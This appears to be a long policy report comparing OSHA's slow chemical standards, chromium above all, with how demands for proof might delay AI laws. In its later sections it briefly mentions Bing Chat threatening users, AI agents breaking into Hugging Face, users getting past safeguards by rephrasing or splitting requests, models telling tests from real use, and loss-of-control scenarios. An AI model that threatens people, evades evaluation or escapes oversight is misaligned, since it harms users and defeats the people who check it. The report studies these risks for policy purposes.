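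Officials and outside experts most often blamed OSHA's delays on new procedures, changing priorities and strict judicial review. Since 1980, Congress and presidents had added steps such as consulting panels of small businesses, which officials said took about eight months. New heads of the agency, who typically stayed about three years, tended to change its priorities. In the late 1990s, a rule on strain injuries occupied nearly 50 people in the standards office, compared with about five for a typical rule, and Congress then cancelled it. Courts require "substantial evidence" for OSHA's standards, a stricter test than most agencies face, so its staff gather data on every industry that uses a substance.

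GAO's figures suggest that scientific doubt was not the main reason standards took so long overall. Health standards, which mostly cover harmful substances and so give opponents toxicology to dispute, took an average of six years and four months. Safety standards, which cover things like scaffolds and forklift trucks, took an average of eight years and six months. Part of the difference is explained by timetables set by Congress or the courts, which applied to 6 of the 23 health standards but only 3 of the 35 safety standards.

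Timetables do not seem to fully explain why safety standards took longer than health standards. The nine standards with timetables took 55 months on average. If each took exactly that long, the remaining health standards averaged about 83 months and the remaining safety standards about 106. The slowest standard was for scaffolds on building sites. GAO's Revae Moran said in Safety+Health's *A delayed process* that the reasons were not documented anywhere.

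The same figures help break down the benzene delay. The lawsuit took a little over two years. Another three years passed before OSHA gave public notice of a new rule in July 1983, and writing that rule took just over four years, which was faster than average. The industry's challenge directly caused the first part of the delay, but the rest also depended on how OSHA responded to losing the case.

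The chromium standard took 12.6 years from first notice to final rule, twice the average for a health standard. If it would otherwise have taken the average time, the circumstances particular to it added about six years. Those include the industry's demands, but OSHA also blamed budget cuts, the rule on strain injuries and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Procedure cannot be completely separated from campaigns. OSHA now prepares a numerical risk assessment for each health standard because the oil industry won the benzene case. *The Science for Profit Model*, an analysis of how corporations influence science, identifies trying to change how officials use evidence as a distinct strategy. Once an industry wins such a change, it can slow later rules without a new campaign against each one.

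### A deadline from a court

OSHA's first chromium limit, adopted in 1971, was 52 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It came from a 1943 recommendation that took no account of cancer. In 1993 the consumer group Public Citizen and a chemical workers' union petitioned for a much lower limit. OSHA agreed there was "clear evidence" of extra lung cancer at the existing limit and promised a proposal by March 1995. It missed all ten of the target dates it set itself.

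A risk assessment OSHA commissioned estimated that 45 years of work at the old limit would cause 88 to 342 extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. It had not separated out the effects of smoking and asbestos, and industry groups urged OSHA to wait for the Johns Hopkins study, which would deal with this problem. The criticism was fair, and in 1998 it helped persuade a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, not to order OSHA to act.

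The new study had smoking histories for most of the workers and found that the workers were 2.24 times as likely to die of lung cancer as unexposed people. OSHA then told the court that it had not finished evaluating the study, and that the study had not shown whether all chromium compounds were equally dangerous. OSHA's lawyer admitted that a rule might take another ten or twenty years. This comes very close to the rising standard of proof that can be a sign of manufactured uncertainty, but here the regulator kept asking for more evidence.

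In December 2002 the court ruled that OSHA had delayed unreasonably. Becker wrote that the duty to use the best available evidence "virtually forbids delay in pursuit of certainty". Pigment makers had argued that their type of chromium was less dangerous than others. Becker answered that even if they were right, thousands of workers exposed to the other types should not have to wait for the proof.

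The judges admitted they had no expertise in setting exposure limits, so they gave the two sides 60 days to agree on a timetable with a mediator's help. In April 2003 the court ordered OSHA to publish a proposal by 4 October 2004 and a final rule by 18 January 2006. OSHA met the first deadline. It got six more weeks for the second because of its work after Hurricane Katrina, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Gets Extension to Publish Hex Chrome Rule* (2006). It published the rule on the new date.

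The deadline led OSHA to issue a rule, but a weaker one than it had proposed, with a limit of 5 micrograms instead of 1. EHS Today's *OSHA Issues New Chrome Rule, Critics Unsatisfied* reports OSHA's explanation that some industries, such as welding, could not meet a lower limit. If risk is proportional to exposure, the new limit would still allow about 8 to 33 extra deaths per 1,000 workers. Public Citizen sued again, and in 2009 the court upheld most of the rule on feasibility grounds.

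GAO found that the nine standards with timetables took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. This suggests that deadlines speed up rulemaking, though at least three of the nine were also exempt from some of the usual procedures, and Congress may set deadlines for rules that are nearly ready. Mine safety officials told GAO that deadlines can lead regulators to set other problems aside.

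Issuing a standard quickly can leave it open to challenge in court. The fastest of the 58 standards took 15 months and set limits for hundreds of air pollutants at once. A court threw it out in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk.

### Reanalysis and disclosure

The court's deadline did not end the dispute over the chromium evidence. *Selected science* (Michaels, Monforton and Lurie, 2006) uses papers from a bankruptcy case to describe the industry's campaign. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a party to the lawsuit, so the account is partly one side's, but it includes some of the original documents. In one, from 1996, consultants suggested getting the raw data from the unfinished Johns Hopkins study "to forestall" OSHA's rule. The industry was telling OSHA to wait for this same study. Consultants later obtained the data and reanalysed them, and OSHA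 rejected most of their criticisms.

The industry also paid for a study of four newer plants, two in the United States and two in Germany, where workers breathed less chromium. The final report of 2002 found that the odds of dying of lung cancer were 4.9 times as high for workers with intermediate exposure, between 1.2 and 5.8 micrograms, as for the least exposed. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 16, so the size of the effect was very uncertain. The lower end of the intermediate exposure range was close to the limit OSHA proposed in 2004. OSHA asked for this kind of data, but the industry did not send it the report.

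The researchers published the results for the American and German plants separately. Only three workers at the two American plants had died of lung cancer. In the German paper, the researchers merged the low- and intermediate-exposure groups, so the higher risk in the intermediate group was no longer visible. They explained that a journal had rejected the German paper, and that the American plants had measured chromium in air and the German ones in urine. The difference in measurement is a real difficulty, but their own plan had called combining workers from both countries crucial for statistical power.

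An independent reanalysis can test choices like these. The reanalysis of the Six Cities study did so without delaying the law, but it took three years and did not end the demands for the data. Researchers also cannot reanalyse a study if they do not know it exists.

Rules on disclosing funding are less burdensome, but OSHA would have learned little about the missing results from the sponsor's name. Michaels and colleagues want parties to certify that they have submitted all relevant data, published or not, and to say whether their researchers were free to publish without the sponsor's consent. Such a rule would have covered the four-plant report, but it might lead companies to commission fewer studies, since they would have to hand over unwelcome results. It would also have to address legal privilege, because the chromium companies had paid their consultants through lawyers to keep the work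 confidential.

Disclosure also cannot reveal measurements that nobody took. MSHA, quoted by WKYU, expected that under its new silica proposal some mine operators would decide that certain miners are unlikely to be exposed and would not test the air those miners breathe.

### Burdens of proof and automatic dates

A legislature can also make a finding of danger unnecessary. GAO contrasts OSHA with the EPA. Congress gave the EPA a list of 187 hazardous air pollutants, and the agency bases its initial limits for them on what technology can achieve, without first having to prove that each one is dangerous. Opponents can still argue about the technology, but a health study will not settle that argument, so there is less reason to wait for one.

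The Delaney clause and the EU's biocides regulation go further and put most of the burden of proof on the producer. Once officials have identified the hazard, the producer must show that an exception applies, if the law has one. In the EU, the dispute then moved to the definition of a hormone disruptor. Such laws also threaten useful products that turn out to be harmless, as saccharin apparently did, and small firms may be unable to afford the tests that would clear them.

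Dates that take effect automatically are most effective when they apply directly to companies. California's AI law took effect on schedule, and no official had to find a model dangerous first. The 2013 deadline for the hormone-disruptor criteria applied only to the Commission, so no product left the market when the deadline passed. But a legislature can always move a date, and companies may have to comply before anyone has worked out the details.

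Rules adopted automatically can also become outdated. The 1970 act required OSHA to adopt existing federal and industry standards within two years, without the usual hearings and comments. OSHA quickly had a full set of rules, but GAO found that the vast majority had never changed. The old chromium limit, one of the adopted standards, lasted 35 years. Congress could require regular reviews, just as it requires the EPA to review its hazardous pollutant standards at least every eight years. But each review would give opponents another chance to ask for more proof, and OSHA would need enough staff and money to carry it out.

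## Would demands for proof slow AI laws if experts agreed?

Nobody has yet stopped an AI law by disputing a risk that most experts accept. Whether someone could depends partly on the law's wording, because some duties bind a company whatever its system does, while others bind it only after an official has judged the system dangerous. The outcome also depends on exactly what experts agree about, which currently varies a lot from one risk to another.

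### Agreement, risk by risk

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest assessment, with contributions from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve faster than researchers can collect evidence about their effects. As a result, governments may adopt useless rules if they act early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

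Experts agree most about discrimination. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists bias, scams and violations of privacy among the harms with clear and established evidence, following the 2025 edition of the international report. Bengio and colleagues left bias out of the 2026 edition because they narrowed its scope to newer risks, not because the evidence had weakened. Still, evidence that hiring software can discriminate does not show how often a particular employer's software does.

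Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws organisers had planted in real software. It is less clear whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more damaging overall, because a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. Their evidence stops before December 2025, and some of it is already out of date. They wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete attack in the real world, but within six months of publication AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

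Experts also accept that AI models contain a lot of knowledge about dangerous biology. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, according to Bommasani and colleagues. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. But their caution does not show that the models would help, and experts still find it hard to say how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining the materials, would hinder someone with good instructions.

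Experts disagree most about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. That September, Chan, Winter and colleagues warned more urgently in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) that if AI systems took over AI research, years of progress might happen in months with barely any human oversight, and the resulting systems might escape human control for good. The same month, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

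The September paper had 22 authors, according to 최 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망*, a report in a Seoul newspaper. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Their expertise makes their views important, but 22 people who chose to sign a paper cannot show what share of their colleagues agree with it. The paper is also mostly about what could happen. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the paper itself lists several things that might slow or prevent the acceleration it describes, including limits on hardware and diminishing returns to research.

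Other researchers regard AI as a normal technology, one that will change society a great deal but gradually, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to adopt it. The best known are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They reject estimates of the probability of a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote this line in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) to argue against the policy Narayanan and Kapoor draw from it.

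Some evidence in the international report supports the two Princeton researchers. AI systems often do better in tests than in real work, and systems that answer expert-level science questions can fail to count the objects in a picture. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI. Kapoor helped write the report and Narayanan advised on it, so they are not outsiders. Their objection about missing data is strong against forecasts that people will lose control of AI, but weak against laws on discrimination or fraud, because those harms already have victims.

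### The argument over "evidence-based AI policy"

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of the most capable AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill in September and said that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". So a demand for proof helped stop an AI bill, but this happened before it became law.

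Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 other researchers made a more careful case that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, arguing that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. This is reasonable for a measure that is costly and hard to reverse, as a ban on saccharin would have been. The researchers also supported incident reporting and monitoring, and asked for research on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

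Casper and colleagues reply that the article's goals are easy to agree with and too vague to use. One of its milestones is a classification of AI risks, but researchers had already published a database of such risks, and the article does not specify what else a satisfactory classification would need. This vagueness is a serious weakness because it allows the standard of proof to keep rising.

More broadly, they argue that the existing evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies decide what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant began threatening some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to study in a laboratory. And a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, but that record is statistically compatible with a risk of disaster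 as high as 28% per launch.

Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is closer to a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

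The distinction is useful, but Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the resistance to process rules. They describe the main drawback of registration as some unintended paperwork and call that risk "practically negligible". Colorado's annual impact assessments were also process rules, and the legislature dropped them after companies called the law unworkable. The comparison is not quite fair, because Colorado's duties fell on small firms that used AI as well as on the large developers the paper mostly has in mind. Still, it shows that a rule that doesn't depend on proof of the hazard can be defeated over its cost.

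They also accuse the 2024 article of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of its 17 authors had ties, not listed in the article, to companies that AI rules might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded firms such as World Labs and Databricks. In October 2024 its authors added a note that "several" of them had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name those authors or their affiliations.

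The criticism is fair, as it was of the toxicology editors who attacked the EU's hormone-disruptor policy. But it does not make the article wrong, and the later behaviour of two of the five points the other way. Li Fei-Fei and Percy Liang both worked on the 2025 California report, which recommended making AI companies disclose more. (Its list of contributors also gives only their Stanford posts.)

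Casper and colleagues then print three unattributed quotations that call for more evidence before anyone acts, and ask the reader to guess which are about AI. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, another from a 1990 paper against climate policy, and the third from Lofgren's letter. The quotations are strikingly similar, but the defenders of saccharin used much the same words and turned out to be right.

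### Lessons from tobacco and oil

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and the heads of two other institutions for advice on how to govern AI. Bommasani and colleagues, several of whom had also written the 2024 article, published their report in June 2025. They define evidence broadly, to include simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with other industries. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

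One lesson drawn from tobacco concerns who holds the facts, since cigarette makers hid what their own research had found. In 1966 the federal government required a single line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this mild wording and fought a South Dakota proposal to print a skull and crossbones. The weaker federal rules then overrode stronger state efforts, and critics fear a federal override of state AI laws would do the same.

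The oil industry is a closer parallel to AI because its own early evidence was a forecast. A report that the American Petroleum Institute commissioned in 1968 said carbon dioxide in the air could plausibly rise by 25% by 2000 and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should have had independent experts check the companies' claims.

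They say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. The comparison is also limited because warming has since confirmed the oil industry's forecasts, while a government that receives a forecast about AI has to decide what to do before it can check. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measures that would be useful whether or not a forecast proves right, such as disclosure, whistleblower protection and outside assessment.

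Three months later, Newsom signed a law based largely on disclosure. His demand for evidence had delayed legislation in California by about a year and led to a milder law. But he had also commissioned people to work out what evidence was needed, and he acted soon after they reported, which suggests he wanted more than delay.

### What companies send to regulators

If AI companies were following the tobacco industry's example, they might flood officials with studies of their own. Scholars call it information capture when a company submits so much technical material that an agency comes to depend on it. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, checked its output against hand-labelled documents, and compared groups after adjusting for comment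 length.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except private individuals. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Most of the sources that businesses cited were websites.

This is evidence against the idea that companies swamp regulators with research through public comments. It is weaker evidence that they have no undue influence, because they can also lobby officials in private, testify to Congress and talk to the press. A party also doesn't need many sources if it aims to make someone else produce them. Tran and colleagues think the lack of evidence conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. But they did not examine what each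 citation was for or whether it influenced anyone, so their data cannot show that delay was the purpose. They also left out reports attached to comments, so they may have missed some of the evidence that companies sent.

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Since the associations often represent the same businesses, Tran and colleagues suspect that the businesses describe their own experience and leave the legal arguments to the associations. That would suit opponents who expect to win on legal authority, and more agreement among scientists would not weaken their legal case.

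Civil society groups as well as businesses used one-sided evidence. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of organisations' citations to their own work, and more of these commenters were civil society groups than companies.

### If experts agreed

Experts already agree about AI bias well enough for it to provide a partial answer. The evidence for bias is among the best established for any harm from AI, yet the EU postponed its duties for hiring and credit software, and Colorado replaced a law written to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Opponents in both places relied on arguments about feasibility and cost, and in Colorado also about legal authority. They did not have to deny that software can discriminate, so stronger agreement about bias would probably have changed little.

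Expert agreement would not bind a legislature. It might sway some legislators, although news of a scientific consensus barely affected support for action in a 27-country climate experiment. In court, agreement would help a government resist a stay of its law, because a judge weighing the public interest would take an agreed danger seriously. It would not help a state defend its law against a claim that federal law overrides it.

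The remaining stage is when an official applies a law to a particular company. The table sorts some duties and powers by what the official would have to establish if experts strongly agreed on the general risk.

| Duty or power | What an official must establish | Room left for doubt about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan (California, New York) | The company is covered and has not published one | Almost none |
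| Have an outside audit (Illinois) | No independent audit took place | Almost none |
| Answer the Commission's questions (EU) | The answer is missing, incomplete or misleading | Almost none |
| Report an incident within 72 hours (New York) | The event counts as an incident | Some, over what caused it |
| Stop an unfair practice (FTC) | Consumers are likely to suffer substantial injury | A good deal |
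| Reduce a model's risks or restrict it (EU) | This model raises a serious concern | A good deal |

The duties at the top are process rules, so a company can't defend itself against them by demanding more proof that AI is dangerous. It could still argue about the duty itself, such as whether an auditor was independent.

Expert agreement would help less with incident reports. Suppose an AI agent damages a hospital's computer network. The agent's developer might blame the customer for giving it the wrong instructions, and the customer might blame an old flaw in the hospital's software. Expert agreement that agents can do such damage doesn't establish what caused it this time. If the law requires reports only of harm that a model caused, the developer can keep investigating while the deadline passes. A duty to report suspected incidents would avoid most of this delay but lead to some false alarms.

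The bottom row leaves the most room for doubt. For example, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, the act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can do this only after its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk.

Even if experts agreed that advanced models can help a beginner make a biological weapon unless safeguards prevent it, the Commission would still have to show that one company's model, with its current safeguards, was a serious concern. If the Commission's testers made 300 attempts to get forbidden instructions out of the model and all of them failed, the developer would call this proof that the safeguards work, although the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. At a 1% failure rate,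 someone else who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The testers would need about 30,000 failed attempts to be equally confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. At ten minutes each, those attempts would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work. A team with automated tools could finish much sooner, but the estimate also holds only if the attempts resemble those of real attackers. Attackers learn from their failures, and Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

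If three of the 300 attempts succeed, the developer could reply that the instructions were too vague to help a beginner, that a search engine or a rival's model would have provided the same information, and that it has since fixed the fault. All of these replies might be true, and checking them would take new studies. The dispute would resemble the one over benzene at 10 ppm.

The Commission would still be in a better position than OSHA was. The word "concern" suggests a lower standard than proof that a significant risk is more likely than not, although the power to enforce these rules dates only from August 2026 and EU courts have not yet decided how much evidence the phrase requires. The act also requires developers of such models to assess and reduce the risks themselves, so the Commission could start from a developer's own assessment and ask why the developer thought its safeguards were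 good enough.

If experts strongly agreed, demands for proof would shift from AI technology as a whole to individual models. These demands could still slow the enforcement of laws that depend on a judgement about a particular model, but would have little effect on laws that require companies to publish or report information.

### How AI differs from chemicals

An AI developer can demand proof that nobody else can supply, because much of the evidence is on developers' computers. Scientists could study benzene by counting deaths among people who had worked with it. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but they usually can't examine it before then or see how customers misuse it.

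The September 2026 warning about automated research illustrates this dependence. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own measurement that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August, compared with 1% five months earlier. The paper proposes that governments place auditors inside the leading developers and require those companies to report such figures, which would let someone check the evidence before anyone had to act on it.

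AI models also change faster than researchers can study them in most cases. In February 2025 Anthropic warned that its next model might need stronger safeguards, and by May it had released Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards. If a regulator had to finish a three-year study, like the Six Cities reanalysis, before restricting a model, the company would replace the model long before the study ended.

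Legislators can reduce this problem by attaching duties to a whole class of models, such as those trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The duty then applies to each new version without a new finding. Casper and colleagues concede that computing power is a poor guide to danger, so such a rule will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They think the rule is acceptable for requiring paperwork, but would want its costs and benefits weighed carefully before it is used to keep a model off the market.

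Speed does not always help those who want to delay a law, though. A cyberattack does its damage at once, unlike silica dust. Bengio and colleagues recorded doubt about whether AI agents could carry one out, but that doubt was gone within months. Doubt about loss of control may last much longer, because there may be no cases to count until it is too late to act.

The most hopeful difference from the cigarette makers is that some AI developers publish evidence against their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released documents reporting that their models were near or at a level that called for extra precautions. A company that has written this would find it awkward to tell a court that the danger is imaginary. In the September paper, senior scientists at several developers went further and called for mandatory reporting and limits on how fast AI advances, though they signed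 as individuals and not on behalf of their employers.

Despite such openness, a company can believe that AI in general is dangerous and still insist that its own model is safe. It may also gain from its warnings, which advertise how powerful its products are, and from rules that smaller rivals can hardly afford. Other companies have no such statements that could be held against them, and xAI challenged Colorado's law in court. If regulators begin to use published warnings as evidence, companies will have a reason to write fewer of them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that already warns firms that an engineer who reports a design fault by email may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. A law that requires these documents and penalises omissions would remove much of that incentive.
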